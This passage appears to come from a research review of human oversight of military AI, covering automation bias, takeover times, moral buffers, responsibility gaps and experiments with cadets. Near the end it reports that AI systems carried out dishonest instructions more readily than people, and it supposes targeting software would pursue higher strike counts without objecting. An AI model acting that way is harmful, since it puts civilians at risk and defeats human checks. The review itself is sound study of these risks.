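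Short experiments are also poorly suited to studying rare errors. If a machine is wrong once in 100 cases, a participant who makes ten decisions has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing a mistake. Researchers therefore make the machine wrong far more often, but participants then learn to distrust it, as many of the Australians did. An officer who has approved 400 good recommendations in a row has learned to trust it, and none of these studies tested anyone with that experience.

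The number of recommendations matters even if people are wary of each one. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Commanders who approve 70 per cent of the staff's targets but only 10 per cent of the system's would order 70 strikes a year from the first and 1,825 from the second. An army could therefore show the reluctance found in the Israeli experiment and still carry out many more attacks. Checking each of the system's targets for ten minutes would take one officer more than eight hours a day.

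Participants could refuse every strike without harming their careers or annoying a superior. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, tired analysts and pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets probably all contributed to reported checks of less than a minute. A reader of Schneier's post thought the Israeli experiment conflicted with reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, and wondered whether participants had been more careful because researchers were watching. The experiment and the reports could both be accurate, since an officer who is free to refuse may hesitate over a strike that they would approve if they had a quota to meet.

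Operators who do not have automation bias can still behave as if they do because of their orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if a force's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with the operator's psychology. They suggest studying this in laboratory experiments on teams. A researcher could have a commander demand more targets every hour and count how many wrong ones the staff still reject.

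## Experiments on taking back control

The cadets and trainees saw each case from its beginning. An operator who takes over from a machine joins a case already under way and has to find out what has happened before deciding what to do. By the time of the takeover, the operator's attention has often drifted to other work. The machine may also be in a state the operator did not expect, which makes its next action hard to predict.

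### What an operator loses while watching

The American engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels, called perception, comprehension and projection. A missile crew at the first level knows that a track is at 6,000 metres and moving at 200 metres a second. At the second, the crew understands that the aircraft is descending along an airline route. At the third, it expects the aircraft to turn towards the airport in about a minute.

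A crew that looks up after a long gap can recover the first level quickly, because the current height and speed are on the screen. The other two levels depend on what happened earlier. An aircraft at 6,000 metres could be an airliner coming in to land or an attacker starting a dive, and the crew has to know the last few minutes of its track to tell which.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, so better awareness does not guarantee a better decision.

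Operators also have to understand the machine itself. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots in the 1990s and described "automation surprises", in which a flight computer does something its crew did not expect. Such computers have many modes and can change between them without a new command. A pilot who doesn't notice the change keeps predicting the aircraft's behaviour from the old mode, and may learn of the mistake only when the aircraft climbs or slows.

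In 2009 a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle worked as designed but used this false height, so it cut the engines to idle, as it would in a normal landing. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of specialists in this field is to work out how displays should show what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and an accident still follows.

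An air-defence crew could have the same trouble with identification modes. If the computer automatically labels a track "hostile" but the crew believes one of its own members did, the crew may treat the label as a human judgment that somebody has already checked.

### Failing to notice that the machine has failed

An operator who has to take over without an alarm must first notice that something is wrong. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested this on 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of position. The computer corrected most of these faults, and when it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to press a key.

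For half the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for some of them and nine for the others. For the remaining half, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The two halves did about equally well at first. After 40 minutes, people whose computer varied were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while people whose computer was constant still caught few. Over the whole experiment, people with the varying computer caught an average of 82 per cent of the faults it missed, compared with 33 per cent for those with the constant one.

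When the computer's reliability stayed constant, whether it was good or bad made no significant difference to how well people watched it. People whose computer missed seven faults in every ten minutes had plenty of evidence that it needed watching, but they still did not watch it well. The researchers' explanation is that people form an early view of a machine and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way.

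A team could therefore catch fewer faults overall even when its computer caught more. A computer that always catches 87.5 per cent of faults, working with a person who notices a third of those it misses, gives a total of about 92 per cent. The varying computer caught only 72 per cent on average, but people noticed 82 per cent of the faults it missed, bringing the total to about 95 per cent.

In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the computer off without warning. People who had used a constant computer then caught more faults than before but never reached the other group's level. Both groups had been good at the task when they practised it by hand.

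Divided attention explains much of why people missed failures. When watching the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. The researchers had also told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so participants neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. People still missed failures when the same laboratory later moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, so poor placement was not to blame. A crew with no other work has the problem Bainbridge described, of staying alert when almost nothing happens, which the 30-minute sessions were too short to test.

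### Deciding after the machine has stopped

Some experiments make the failure obvious, so they measure only how well people recover, not whether they notice it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with a computer's help. They tested five levels of automation, from no help to a computer that decided everything. When the computer stopped working, people who had relied on it took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and people had the most trouble after full automation.

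The people who had relied on the computer could still report the basic facts of the journey, but they were worse at explaining what those facts meant for the decision, which is the second level of Endsley's model of situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the change from working out a problem to watching the computer's answer appear. Understanding suffered less at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the choice.

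People can sometimes return to manual control without performing worse. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had a computer do one of them for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this four times, and their performance after taking a task back was not significantly worse than before. However, they had been away from the task for only ten minutes and had practised it just beforehand. Operators who are away for hours may recover less easily.

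In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different levels of automation. They found that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis gave each study a score from −1 to 1 for how consistently a result rose or fell as automation increased.

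| As automation increased | Average score | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

The gain in routine work is the best supported of these results. Of the nine studies of failure, five found that more automation made recovery worse and three found no effect. Five studies found a loss of situation awareness, four found no difference and two found an improvement. The scores record only whether differences were statistically significant, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size in seconds or mistakes.

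The damage seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In studies that compared these two kinds of machine, the score for recovery was −0.90. Judging by the published results, that score comes from only two studies, so it is tentative but worth pursuing. On a Patriot battery, the dividing line falls roughly between automatic identification and semiautomatic engagement, where the computer also ranks the threats.

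*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion with a simulated weapon release. A computer found and identified the target, and in one condition the pilot kept the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots in that condition responded faster in a monitoring task than under full automation. The result supports keeping the person in the loop, but only because having to act kept the pilots alert. It does not show that they would have recognised a wrong target.

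### The dispute over realistic plants

Fourteen of the 18 pooled studies tested students, and most of the tasks were simple. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator for *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of three followed written procedures with a computer that did varying amounts of the work. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to recognise this and close a second valve to stop the plant losing coolant. Crews dealt with the fault about equally well at every level of automation, and their measured situation awareness rose as the computer did more.

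*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes three more simulator studies. In one, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable ones, but did not find the drop in performance they had expected. In another, automated procedures sped up routine work and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. The reported statistics imply only about six participants, and most were engineers, not licensed operators.

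In the third study, the researchers tried to calculate the level of automation in six scenarios from records of which automatic devices had been active and for how long. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing the formula. A targeting staff that uses one program to search video, another to rank targets and a third to pair them with weapons would be just as hard to place on a single scale. A rule that caps the "level of automation" would therefore leave a lot of room for argument about what that level was.

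Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 study:

- The computer that helped the crews never failed. A valve in the plant did, and a helper that keeps working would be expected to help.
- Crews rated how important various readings had been, after the scenario had ended. That is different from knowing what the readings were at the time.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
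- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- The crews themselves reported more difficulty with being out of the loop as automation increased.

The two researchers answered the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on speed or performance. They also argued that real accidents often begin with a faulty valve or sensor while the automation carries on as designed. The Turkish Airlines crash happened this way, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the stuck valve as the wrong kind of failure.

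For attack decisions, though, the first objection matters most. Automation may well help a crew whose launcher jams while the computer goes on tracking correctly, since that crew is in much the same position as the plant crews. A crew whose computer has labelled an airliner "hostile" is in a different position, because the computer meant to help them has made the error. Plant crews also had instruments that showed the stuck valve independently of the procedure computer. The simulator results give good reason to doubt that trained crews always lose understanding as automation increases, but they don't show what happens when the machine itself is wrong. Wickens and colleagues also accept that it is unsettled how the effect applies to complex real work.

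### Hands on the wheel

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars, where a computer drives until an alarm signals the driver to resume. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning was a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a phone or looking at another task slowed them.

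Drivers can take much longer to resume control when they choose the moment themselves. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between about two and 26 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. A system designed only for the average would give many drivers too little time.

These times record when a driver brakes, steers or switches the automation off, but not when the driver understands the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested that in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan and say how fast each was moving. People's memory of the layout stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

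A driver can be steering within three seconds and still not know, ten seconds later, which car is gaining from behind. In Endsley's terms, perception returns first, and projection, which depends on judging speeds, returns last. A test that measures only the time until the operator touches the controls would count this driver as recovered.

In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on the first step, the drift of attention, as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, and others did not.

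The order of recovery probably applies to weapons as well as cars, because it depends on how long people need to watch moving things before they can predict them. The recovery times apply less well. Missile crews are trained, work in teams and have rehearsed their actions, so they may reach the controls faster than a motorist who was reading. But it is harder for them to regain an understanding of the situation, because a driver looks up and sees the road itself, while a crew sees symbols drawn by a computer. If the computer has merged two aircraft into one track, the crew cannot separate them by studying the screen more closely.

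A driver who doesn't understand the situation can usually slow down, which is often safe and gains time. For a weapons operator, the value of stopping two seconds after an alarm depends on the target. Halting an attack on a suspected launcher is a sensible precaution because the operator can look again, although the launcher may be lost. Halting fire against an incoming missile is risky because the operator may have no later chance to stop it.

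Drivers in experiments also know that a takeover is coming, because they volunteered for one, and many go through several takeovers. People tend to miss a machine's first failure and do better on later ones. A crew facing its first failure after months of quiet watches would probably do worse than the averages suggest.

### Several drones, many tracks

While taking back control of one machine, an operator who supervises several may leave the others unattended. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes an American proposal for up to five drones to accompany one fighter, whose pilot would direct them and could take control of any of them. Having the pilot nearby avoids the delay of a few seconds when signals travel by satellite to a distant operator, and makes jamming harder. But Enemark argues that human control means little unless the pilot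 can override a drone in time to prevent the harm, and doubts that pilots in combat would have that time.

The average time a drone waits for the pilot's decision grows faster than the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs a decision about once a minute, at random moments, and each decision takes ten seconds. With three drones, the pilot is busy half the time, and by the standard formula for such a queue, a request waits five seconds on average. The average wait rises to ten seconds with four drones and 25 seconds with five. These figures assume the pilot does nothing else, so the waits would be longer for this pilot, who is also flying an aircraft.

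Experiments on military personnel have been too small to show whether military operators are immune to the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning list two on drone control among the realistic studies that failed to show it. One, by Calhoun and colleagues in 2009, had six participants. In the other, published by Cummings and Mitchell in 2007, operators supervised four drones, with three people at each level of automation. Operators did somewhat worse when the computer acted unless they vetoed it, especially when plans changed often, but the difference could have been due to chance, and only an enormous effect would have been clear in groups that small.

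Air traffic control is the closest civilian equivalent to watching many radar tracks. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) gave participants in a simulation a simple tool that highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and a second, more highly automated tool. The researchers conclude that having both could help when the advanced tool fails and the highlighting still works. When the highlighting failed too, participants were worse at noticing the advanced tool's failure, apparently because they had come to look mainly where the highlighting directed them.

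Targeting software often combines tools in this way. A simple program that marks vehicles and one that recommends which to strike may fail for the same reason, such as a decoy or a bad camera. If so, the simple program would fail just when the analyst needed it.

### A budget of 83 seconds

An object that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 83 seconds, but the crew has far less time than that. In this hypothetical case, the launcher stands beside the place it defends, and the interceptor averages 500 metres a second and must hit the object at least 4 kilometres away. The computer takes ten seconds to confirm the track and label it.

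| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Flight of the object from detection to arrival | 83 |
| Last 4 kilometres, when interception is too late | −13 |
| Flight of the interceptor over 4 kilometres | −8 |
| Computer confirms and labels the track | −10 |
| Left for the crew | 52 |

If the crew takes three seconds to reach the controls, it has 49 seconds left. If it then needs 20 seconds to judge how the object is moving, as people did with cars, it has 29 seconds to decide whether the object is an attacker and whether to fire. That might be enough for one track. If the crew has to find the right track among nine, dividing the 49 seconds equally leaves about five seconds to look at each.

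The budget is very sensitive to speed. Let *D* be the distance at detection, *d* the closest acceptable distance for interception, *v* the object's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *m* the computer's processing time. The crew's share is

(*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *m*

Doubling the speed to 600 metres a second cuts the first term from 70 seconds to 35 but leaves the other two unchanged. The crew then has 17 seconds instead of 52, a loss of about two-thirds.

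A late handover causes a similar problem. Suppose the object flies at the original 300 metres a second, but the computer handles the track alone for 30 seconds after labelling it before handing it to the crew. The crew then has 22 seconds, or 19 once it reaches the controls. It could still press a button in time, but it needs 20 seconds to judge the object's movement. An operator who had followed the track since detection would already know most of what the crew is trying to learn, and could spend those 19 seconds on the decision.

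## Responsibility when a machine takes part

An officer who approves a strike that a machine recommended may feel less responsible for the deaths than one who found the target unaided. This would make strikes more dangerous if people who feel less responsible attack more readily or check less carefully. Whether the officer deserves blame for a wrong strike and whether the officer receives it are separate questions.

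### How a display could become a moral buffer

Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a display can act as a moral buffer between its users and the harm they cause.

Cummings's argument starts with physical distance. American forces had recently hit targets in Iraq with missiles that could travel more than 1,000 miles. Cummings cites Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who argues that the farther soldiers are from the enemy, the less they resist killing. Grossman reports that a significant number refuse to kill in hand-to-hand fighting, but almost nobody refuses to fire from far away. Video screens and thermal sights add emotional distance.

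Cummings supports this with the obedience studies that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner" who made mistakes in a memory test. The learner was working with Milgram, and the shocks were fake. By Cummings's account, 70 per cent of volunteers refused when they could see the learner, but only 35 per cent refused when the learner was elsewhere and out of contact. Milgram thought that people who cannot see suffering know about it only in the abstract, just as a bombardier knows that bombs kill but feels little emotion about it.

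The computer then comes to look like an authority. People readily treat a computer as if it had a will of its own, especially when it acts by itself and gives them little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers. In 29 interviews that Cummings cites, even computer science students held computers partly responsible for errors.

Cummings's example of such an authority is APACHE, a program that helps hospitals judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors. But if the program is usually right, overworked staff may start to follow it by default, and a doctor who turns off life support can then feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings presents this as a risk and does not report any case of it.

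In the last step, the user feels less responsible for causing the harm. Cummings suggests that the computer adds to the diffusion of responsibility by becoming another member of the group. Designers should therefore involve as few people as possible in each decision. Cummings also criticises a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because the dog made planning a deadly attack feel more like a game.

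Older cruise missiles took months of planning, and nobody could redirect them after launch. Cummings feared that commanders would deliberate less if they could redirect a missile within minutes on a computer's recommendation.

Milgram's results support the step about distance better than the step about authority. The authority in those studies was a person giving orders, and the machine only delivered the shocks. Cummings also says that people who use weapons displays have their own authority to make decisions, which Milgram's volunteers lacked. Distance and machine advice can also occur separately. An analyst can study a screen 1,000 miles from the target without any advice from software, and a soldier at a checkpoint can get advice from software about a man 20 metres away. A good drone camera may show its operator more of the victims than a bomber crew would see.

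Being close to the victims does not guarantee restraint either. In 2020, the Brereton inquiry reported credible evidence that 25 Australian military personnel had been involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan (Boshuijzen-van Burken et al.).

Some newer evidence suggests that treating a machine as an agent affects how people assign responsibility. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by Petersen and Almor of cases in which an AI system had caused harm. People assigned responsibility differently when they read that "Dr. AI advised" something than when they read that somebody had used the system to give the advice. The wording had more effect on people with little experience of such systems. The participants were onlookers judging a case, so the study does not show how an officer would feel about their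 own decision.

### Feeling responsible, deserving blame and receiving it

In a hypothetical case, software labels a bus as a rocket launcher. A commander has 20 seconds to decide, cannot see the original pictures, and approves a strike that kills the passengers. If the software creates a moral buffer, the commander feels less responsible for these deaths than for a mistake made without software. Experiments can test this because it is a claim about psychology.

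The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons can do things for which nobody can fairly be blamed. This claim is known as the responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes his example of an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The bombing is deliberate and does not result from a targeting error. The system learns from experience and makes its own decisions, so no person could fully control or predict what it would do. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to blame its designers or the commander who sent it, and that blaming a machine makes no sense because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

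Sparrow's argument assumes that the machine itself makes decisions. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* points out that writers who say weapons "choose their own targets" already treat them as agents. Sparrow's argument is weaker for decision-support systems, because a person makes the choice. For example, the commander who approved the strike on the bus could have refused.

There could still be a gap in responsibility if the commander had no way of knowing that the label was wrong. According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), moral responsibility usually requires that a person helped cause the harm and understood the situation well enough. The commander helped cause the deaths but may not have understood enough to deserve much blame. That does not excuse whoever bought unreliable software, hid the pictures from the commander or set the 20-second limit.

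The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest operator takes the blame for something they could hardly control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, an operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system's reputation and its builders. In the bus case, a court martial might convict the commander while nobody investigates the purchase of the software. Elish's claim is about what institutions do, so the best evidence for it would come from inquiries and trials.

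Sparrow and Elish could both be right about the same strike, if nobody deserved the blame and an operator received it anyway.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) report a civilian experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated a harmful task to a machine than when they delegated it to another person. Those participants had chosen to delegate, whereas Elish discusses operators whose employers put them in charge of a machine.

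A common reply to Sparrow is that commanders remain answerable whatever software they use. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence institute in Hawaii, argues that a human being is always accountable for what they did or failed to do. It adds that critics of opaque algorithms forget how opaque human decisions are under stress, when memory, fear and time pressure affect them. Software can at least keep a detailed record of the information used in a decision.

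This is a good answer to the fear that nobody will be accountable for a strike, because an armed force can decide beforehand who will be. It also fits Heller's view that the people who set an autonomous weapon's targeting rules made the decision to kill. But making a commander accountable does not make it fair to blame them. A log might show that the commander approved the strike on the bus after 11 seconds. Without records of the time limit, the staffing and the software's test results, that log could make it easier to blame the commander alone. People have already begun to argue about blame for real attacks, including the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

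The reply also leaves the moral buffer untouched, because an officer can know that they are answerable without feeling responsible.

### Belgian cadets as drone operators

Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and in Lille and Ghent have tested how responsible military personnel feel when software helps them. In a pilot study reported in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators.

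Each cadet looked at a grid of 2,500 squares that represented a radar display. A hundred of the squares each held ten allied soldiers, and in two-thirds of the trials another square held an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies. Their chance of dying was 50 per cent in the squares next to the enemy and fell by ten percentage points with each further square, to 10 per cent five squares away.

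The hard trials had 10, 20 or 30 allies within that range. If 20 allies were three squares away, for example, an attack would kill 6 of them on average (20 × 0.3), one more than holding fire would.

The cadets did 45 trials with each of three levels of help. At the lowest level, the system only drew a ring around the danger area. At the middle level, it also showed the risk to allies on a coloured scale. At the highest, it drew the ring and recommended whichever choice would result in fewer allied deaths on average. After each set of trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

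| Help from the system | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ring only | 84 | 94.1 per cent |
| Information about risk | 72 | 92.6 per cent |
| Recommendation | 59 | 95.8 per cent |

Information and recommendations each significantly reduced felt responsibility, though the difference between them could be due to chance. Information alone lowered the rating by 12 points, even though the cadet still made the whole choice. But a rating of 59 is still well towards the "entirely responsible" end of the scale, and the full drop of about 26 points is only an eighth of the scale's range.

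The cadets did not attack significantly more or less often as help increased. But this is weak evidence about whether they deferred to the system, because the system recommended attacking about as often as holding fire. Of the 15 combinations of numbers and distances in the hard trials, attacking had lower expected losses in seven, holding fire did in seven, and one was a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore have attacked in about half of the hard trials, and cadets attacked in 54 per cent of them overall.

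The unchanged attack rate is evidence against the idea that cadets become generally more willing to fire when they feel less responsible, but with only 31 cadets, the study could have missed a modest effect. Salatino and colleagues also suspect that the losses were so easy to calculate that the system had little room to influence the cadets.

The pilot study also did not find that cadets thought less carefully with recommendations. They took about as long to decide as they did without them, except when there was no enemy on the screen, and made slightly better choices than with information alone. However, the recommendations were always right by the game's own standard, so cadets had no mistakes to catch.

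### Measuring agency by estimates of time

People may say they feel responsible because it sounds better, so the researchers also measured the sense of agency indirectly. People tend to perceive the time between an action and its result as shorter when they act voluntarily than when they are passive, an effect psychologists call intentional binding. In the pilot, a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each cadet confirmed a choice, and the cadet estimated the delay. Lower estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency.

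Salatino and colleagues expected the estimates to rise with the amount of help, as they had in a 2012 flight simulation by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, but found no significant difference between the three levels of help. The levels may have been too similar, or the estimates may not measure what people mean when they say they feel responsible.

The estimates did differ by type of trial, averaging about 380 milliseconds in the hard trials and 350 in the easy ones, which suggests that cadets felt less agency when allies were at risk. The researchers urge caution about this result because their program used each delay 15 times at each level of help but did not divide the delays equally between hard and easy trials. If a cadet's 15 hard trials happened to include seven short delays, five medium ones and three long ones, the average delay would be 420 milliseconds instead of 500, and the cadet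 might give lower estimates simply because the delays were shorter.

The program mixed the delays at random, so most of these differences should cancel out across 31 cadets. The flaw also does not affect the comparison between levels of help, since each level had the same delays overall. That comparison still shows no effect, although a small study can easily miss one.

### Aggressive, cautious and mistaken advice

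*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same group. Cadets again played drone operators, sometimes alone, sometimes with advice from an aggressive AI and sometimes with advice from a cautious one. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than alone.

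If feeling less responsible made cadets attack more, they should have done so with both AIs. The advice itself is therefore more likely to have changed their decisions. The indirect measure of agency was higher in the difficult cases, the opposite of the pilot study's result, so it is hard to draw any conclusion from it.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) made the task more realistic. They tested 36 cadets and officers on scenarios that included risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. Participants reviewed each scenario before the AI gave its advice, and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale.

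Felt responsibility averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it. It averaged 71 with a 4-second time limit and 73 with a 15-second one. Both differences are small on a 200-point scale. Participants attacked in 60 per cent of the morally difficult cases. Salatino and colleagues report that the type of scenario affected how often participants attacked, but they do not report an effect of AI or the time limit.

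In both the pilot and this study, participants gave their ratings after making their decisions. A cadet who has just followed a machine's advice has reason to say that the decision was not entirely their own. Feeling less responsible could therefore be a result of following the advice rather than a cause of it.

*Split-Second Decisions* reports a similar experiment on cadets and officers, in which some of the AI's advice was obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when they had little time. But when the AI was wrong, they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility, which suggests that they did not simply hand responsibility to the machine.

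*Split-Second Decisions* reports that the difficult scenarios in that experiment came from officers, who chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time. A recommendation to attack therefore often went against what most of the officers would have done. This makes the experiment the Belgian study most relevant to a dangerous mistake. It shows that wrong advice can change military decisions and that people feel less responsible when they have advice, but not that either effect causes the other.

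### Orders, limited choices and trusted advisers

Émilie Caspar, a psychologist at Ghent University who helped to run the Belgian studies, had earlier studied people who harm others under orders. In a 2016 experiment with civilians, she and three colleagues let participants gain money by harming another participant, in some cases with a painful electric shock. Sometimes the participants chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. When they were following orders, they perceived the delay between pressing a key and its result as longer, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. Their brains also responded less to the result.

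Most research on the brain and the sense of agency has used easily recruited volunteers and tasks with no moral content, as Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) point out in introducing a study of moral decisions. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Caspar's group in which people with a stronger sense of agency behaved more considerately towards others. This is one of the few direct links between agency and moral behaviour, but it is a correlation, and considerate people may simply feel more in charge of what they do.

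An order differs from a recommendation because the person who gives an order expects obedience. The difference shrinks if a military makes it awkward for officers to reject software's recommendations, or sets quotas that officers can meet only by approving most recommendations. Officers in that position would be closer to Caspar's participants than to the Belgian cadets, who could freely ignore the advice.

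In a civilian experiment, Faas and colleagues examined how much choice people need to feel responsible. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone online. In each of ten emergencies, such as bad weather, participants had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their responsibility.

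People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. But people made better decisions only when they had a single action, because the AI had already chosen a safe one. They could reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

This gives some support to Sharkey's preference for letting a person choose among several targets instead of approving a single one. But the comparison is imperfect, because rejecting the AI's action did nothing to save the drone, whereas refusing a strike can save a busload of people. A commander with one recommended target therefore still has a real choice. Designers could also add a second option so bad that nobody would pick it. Faas and colleagues warn against such false choices, which would make an operator look responsible without giving them real control.

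In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a familiar adviser could change the moral choices of American military cadets. For three months, 62 cadets on a strategy course worked in a realistic simulated command post, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. They could sacrifice all the soldiers, which would kill 6 million people, sacrifice all the civilians, which would kill 4 million, or choose one of three compromises in between.

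The cadets first chose on their own. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser moved toward that choice. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

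Many cadets advised by the robot said they distrusted its moral judgment. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot changed about as many minds as the human adviser, so people may not need to see a machine as a moral authority to be influenced by it. With groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of 25 percentage points between the two advisers. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again.

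Few cadets said they were just doing what the adviser told them, and most gave moral reasons for their new choices. Tossell and colleagues did not measure how responsible the cadets felt, so the study shows that advice can change moral choices but not whether a moral buffer contributed to the change.

### Whether feeling less responsible changes behaviour

These military experiments show fairly consistently that people report feeling less responsible when software helps them, and several show that advice changes decisions. None shows that people attack more or check less because they feel less responsible. The advice could cause both effects without either causing the other.

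The nearest evidence about checking comes from a civilian flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000. According to Cummings, participants who were told they would have to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. Professional pilots, by contrast, had checked more only if they already felt accountable.

These studies make it plausible that people who feel less responsible would check less. But a person can check carefully to avoid embarrassment in front of a researcher without feeling responsible for a death. The simulations also did not involve killing, so they cannot show what happens when an officer has a strong moral reason to check again.

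The clearest changes in moral behaviour come from civilian experiments on cheating, published in *Nature* in 2025. The 13 studies had more than 8,000 participants, according to Disabled World's summary. In tasks such as reporting the result of a die roll for money, 95 per cent of people were honest when they acted alone, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they delegated the task to an AI by setting it a goal.

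Scientific American reported that people were especially likely to cheat when they could give instructions that did not explicitly ask for it. Vague instructions may have let them benefit from cheating without thinking of themselves as cheats. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* adds that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A military staff could create similar conditions by telling software to find more targets per day without saying how much risk to civilians would be acceptable. The software might follow such an instruction where a human analyst might object.

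Another civilian experiment suggests that some people use AI to avoid feeling responsible. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to give to someone else, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. People were more likely to involve it if they held it more responsible, or if they were generally more considerate towards others. The researchers suggest that considerate people have more to gain from involving an AI, because acting selfishly would otherwise trouble them more.

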